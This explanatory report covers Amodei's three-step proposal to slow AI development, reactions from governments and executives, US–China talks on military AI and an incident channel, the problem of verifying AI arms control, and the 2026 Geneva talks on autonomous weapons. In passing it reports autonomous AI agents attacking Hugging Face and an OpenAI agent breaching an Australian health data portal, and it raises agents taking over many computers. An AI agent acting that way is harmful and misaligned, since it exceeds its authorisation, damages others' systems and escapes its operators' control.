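On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He worried that AI was helping to build its own successors, and that future agents might behave like those that attacked Hugging Face but do far more damage. He warned that within six to 12 months, such agents could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

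Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

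He also supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so that it would not overtake the United States during a slowdown. This fits his view that careful developers should lead, but it makes the last step harder, because he was also asking China to cooperate.

Other AI executives were mostly supportive. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the call but doubted that research itself would slow. He suggested that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would protect people from criminal misuse, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on a model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

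The governments were much less receptive. President Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead, and China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports. The state-run Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins", which is close to the race game's assumption of total enmity.

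In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks what China would have to lead in, by how much, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and allies also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume America would still control its own AI if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

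The last question is a serious problem for anyone who wants to race. It is the guardianship dilemma again, and it resembles Locke's reply to Hobbes that people shouldn't escape polecats by submitting to a lion. A system that gives only a modest advantage is easier to control, but it also gives less reason to take the risks of racing.

Outside evaluators are the most practical part of Amodei's plan, since a company can admit them without waiting for a competitor to do the same. They would also be useful whatever happens with China. But if no one has the authority to stop a company from using a dangerous model, an evaluator who finds one can only report it.

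### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments had already taken small steps. In 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to start government talks on AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold further talks by November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI.

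Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi had told Trump the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

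Trump also announced that the two would develop "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was still a notable change, because he had spent September rejecting limits on AI.

The agreement as Bessent described it would be easy to keep without changing much. A hurried approval would count as human involvement, and "major" could exclude a drone that attacks a single patrol boat. The agreement would also allow most of what the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is likely to buy. A more useful version would define a major action and specify what the human must be able to see and stop.

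The incident channel may do more good, because an autonomous cyberattack could look like an act of war. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has already accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. As an American ally, Australia could treat this as an accident. China might be less willing to do so if an AI agent entered one of its military networks.

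For the channel to work, each government has to know what its own companies' agents are doing. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted by VOA, thinks both governments would need laws requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. The July attack shows how difficult this could be. After it ended, OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents were probably responsible. If the agents had attacked a Chinese ministry, an American official who answered the hotline during that week could honestly have said they knew nothing about it.

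### What inspectors could check

A stronger agreement would limit the weapons themselves, but neither side would want to obey it while the other cheated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this problem with nuclear inspections. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off.

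Nothing comparable exists for AI. A drone that asks permission before attacking and one that doesn't could have identical bodies, engines and cameras. Even if inspectors could examine the software, engineers could replace it an hour later. Fujimoto and Benz note that researchers who study the internal workings of models don't yet have methods that experts would generally accept as conclusive. AI also changes faster than diplomats negotiate, and private companies rather than governments develop most of it.

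Two agreements from 1972 show what can happen without inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons, but the Soviet Union signed it and ran a huge secret programme anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships. This agreement didn't need inspectors, because a captain could see whether the other ship was breaking the rules. It lasted and probably prevented some accidents.

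AI agreements would be easier to enforce if, like the naval example, they limited behaviour that the other side can observe. For example, China and America could agree to keep armed drones a certain distance from each other's ships, whatever software the drones run. Governments could also monitor very large data centres, which are hard to hide, though this would miss small military models that can run on a laptop. Fujimoto and Benz discuss confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation before anyone agrees to limits. These measures would not stop a government determined to cheat, but they could keep two frightened governments from overestimating each other's weapons.

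A government can build weapons and negotiate at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while each had thousands of warheads. A government that fears its enemy will cheat has good reason to keep some defences during the talks, but not to refuse to talk.

### The Geneva conference

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2021 some powers in these talks opposed binding limits, partly because they feared that their enemies or armed groups might develop the weapons, according to the South China Morning Post's *A future with ‘killer robots’?*.

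The treaty's members met again in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement that year. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that government experts had already agreed on what rules might contain, but not on whether they should be binding. Before the meeting, Washington proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel indicated they would oppose binding rules.

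The conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Safak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*), so the members agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). A group of experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

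The experts now have a text to write and a deadline, so this is more than another promise to talk. But the 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block the result. Campaigners blamed Russia for much of the obstruction. Russia is also one of the enemies that other countries cite as a reason to build such weapons, so it can both block limits and strengthen the case against limits.

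Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. In October, 163 states backed a call at the United Nations to negotiate an agreement. Countries tired of waiting for consensus did this in the 1990s and created the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. The United States never joined, but WGCU reports that it reduced its stockpile.

The landmine ban also shows the limits of a treaty that the most dangerous countries don't join. Russia never joined either, and its invasion of Ukraine led Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states to leave so that they could defend their borders with mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure. It might last longer if it banned weapons that choose people as targets but allowed defences against incoming missiles and drones, since a threatened country could then protect itself without leaving.
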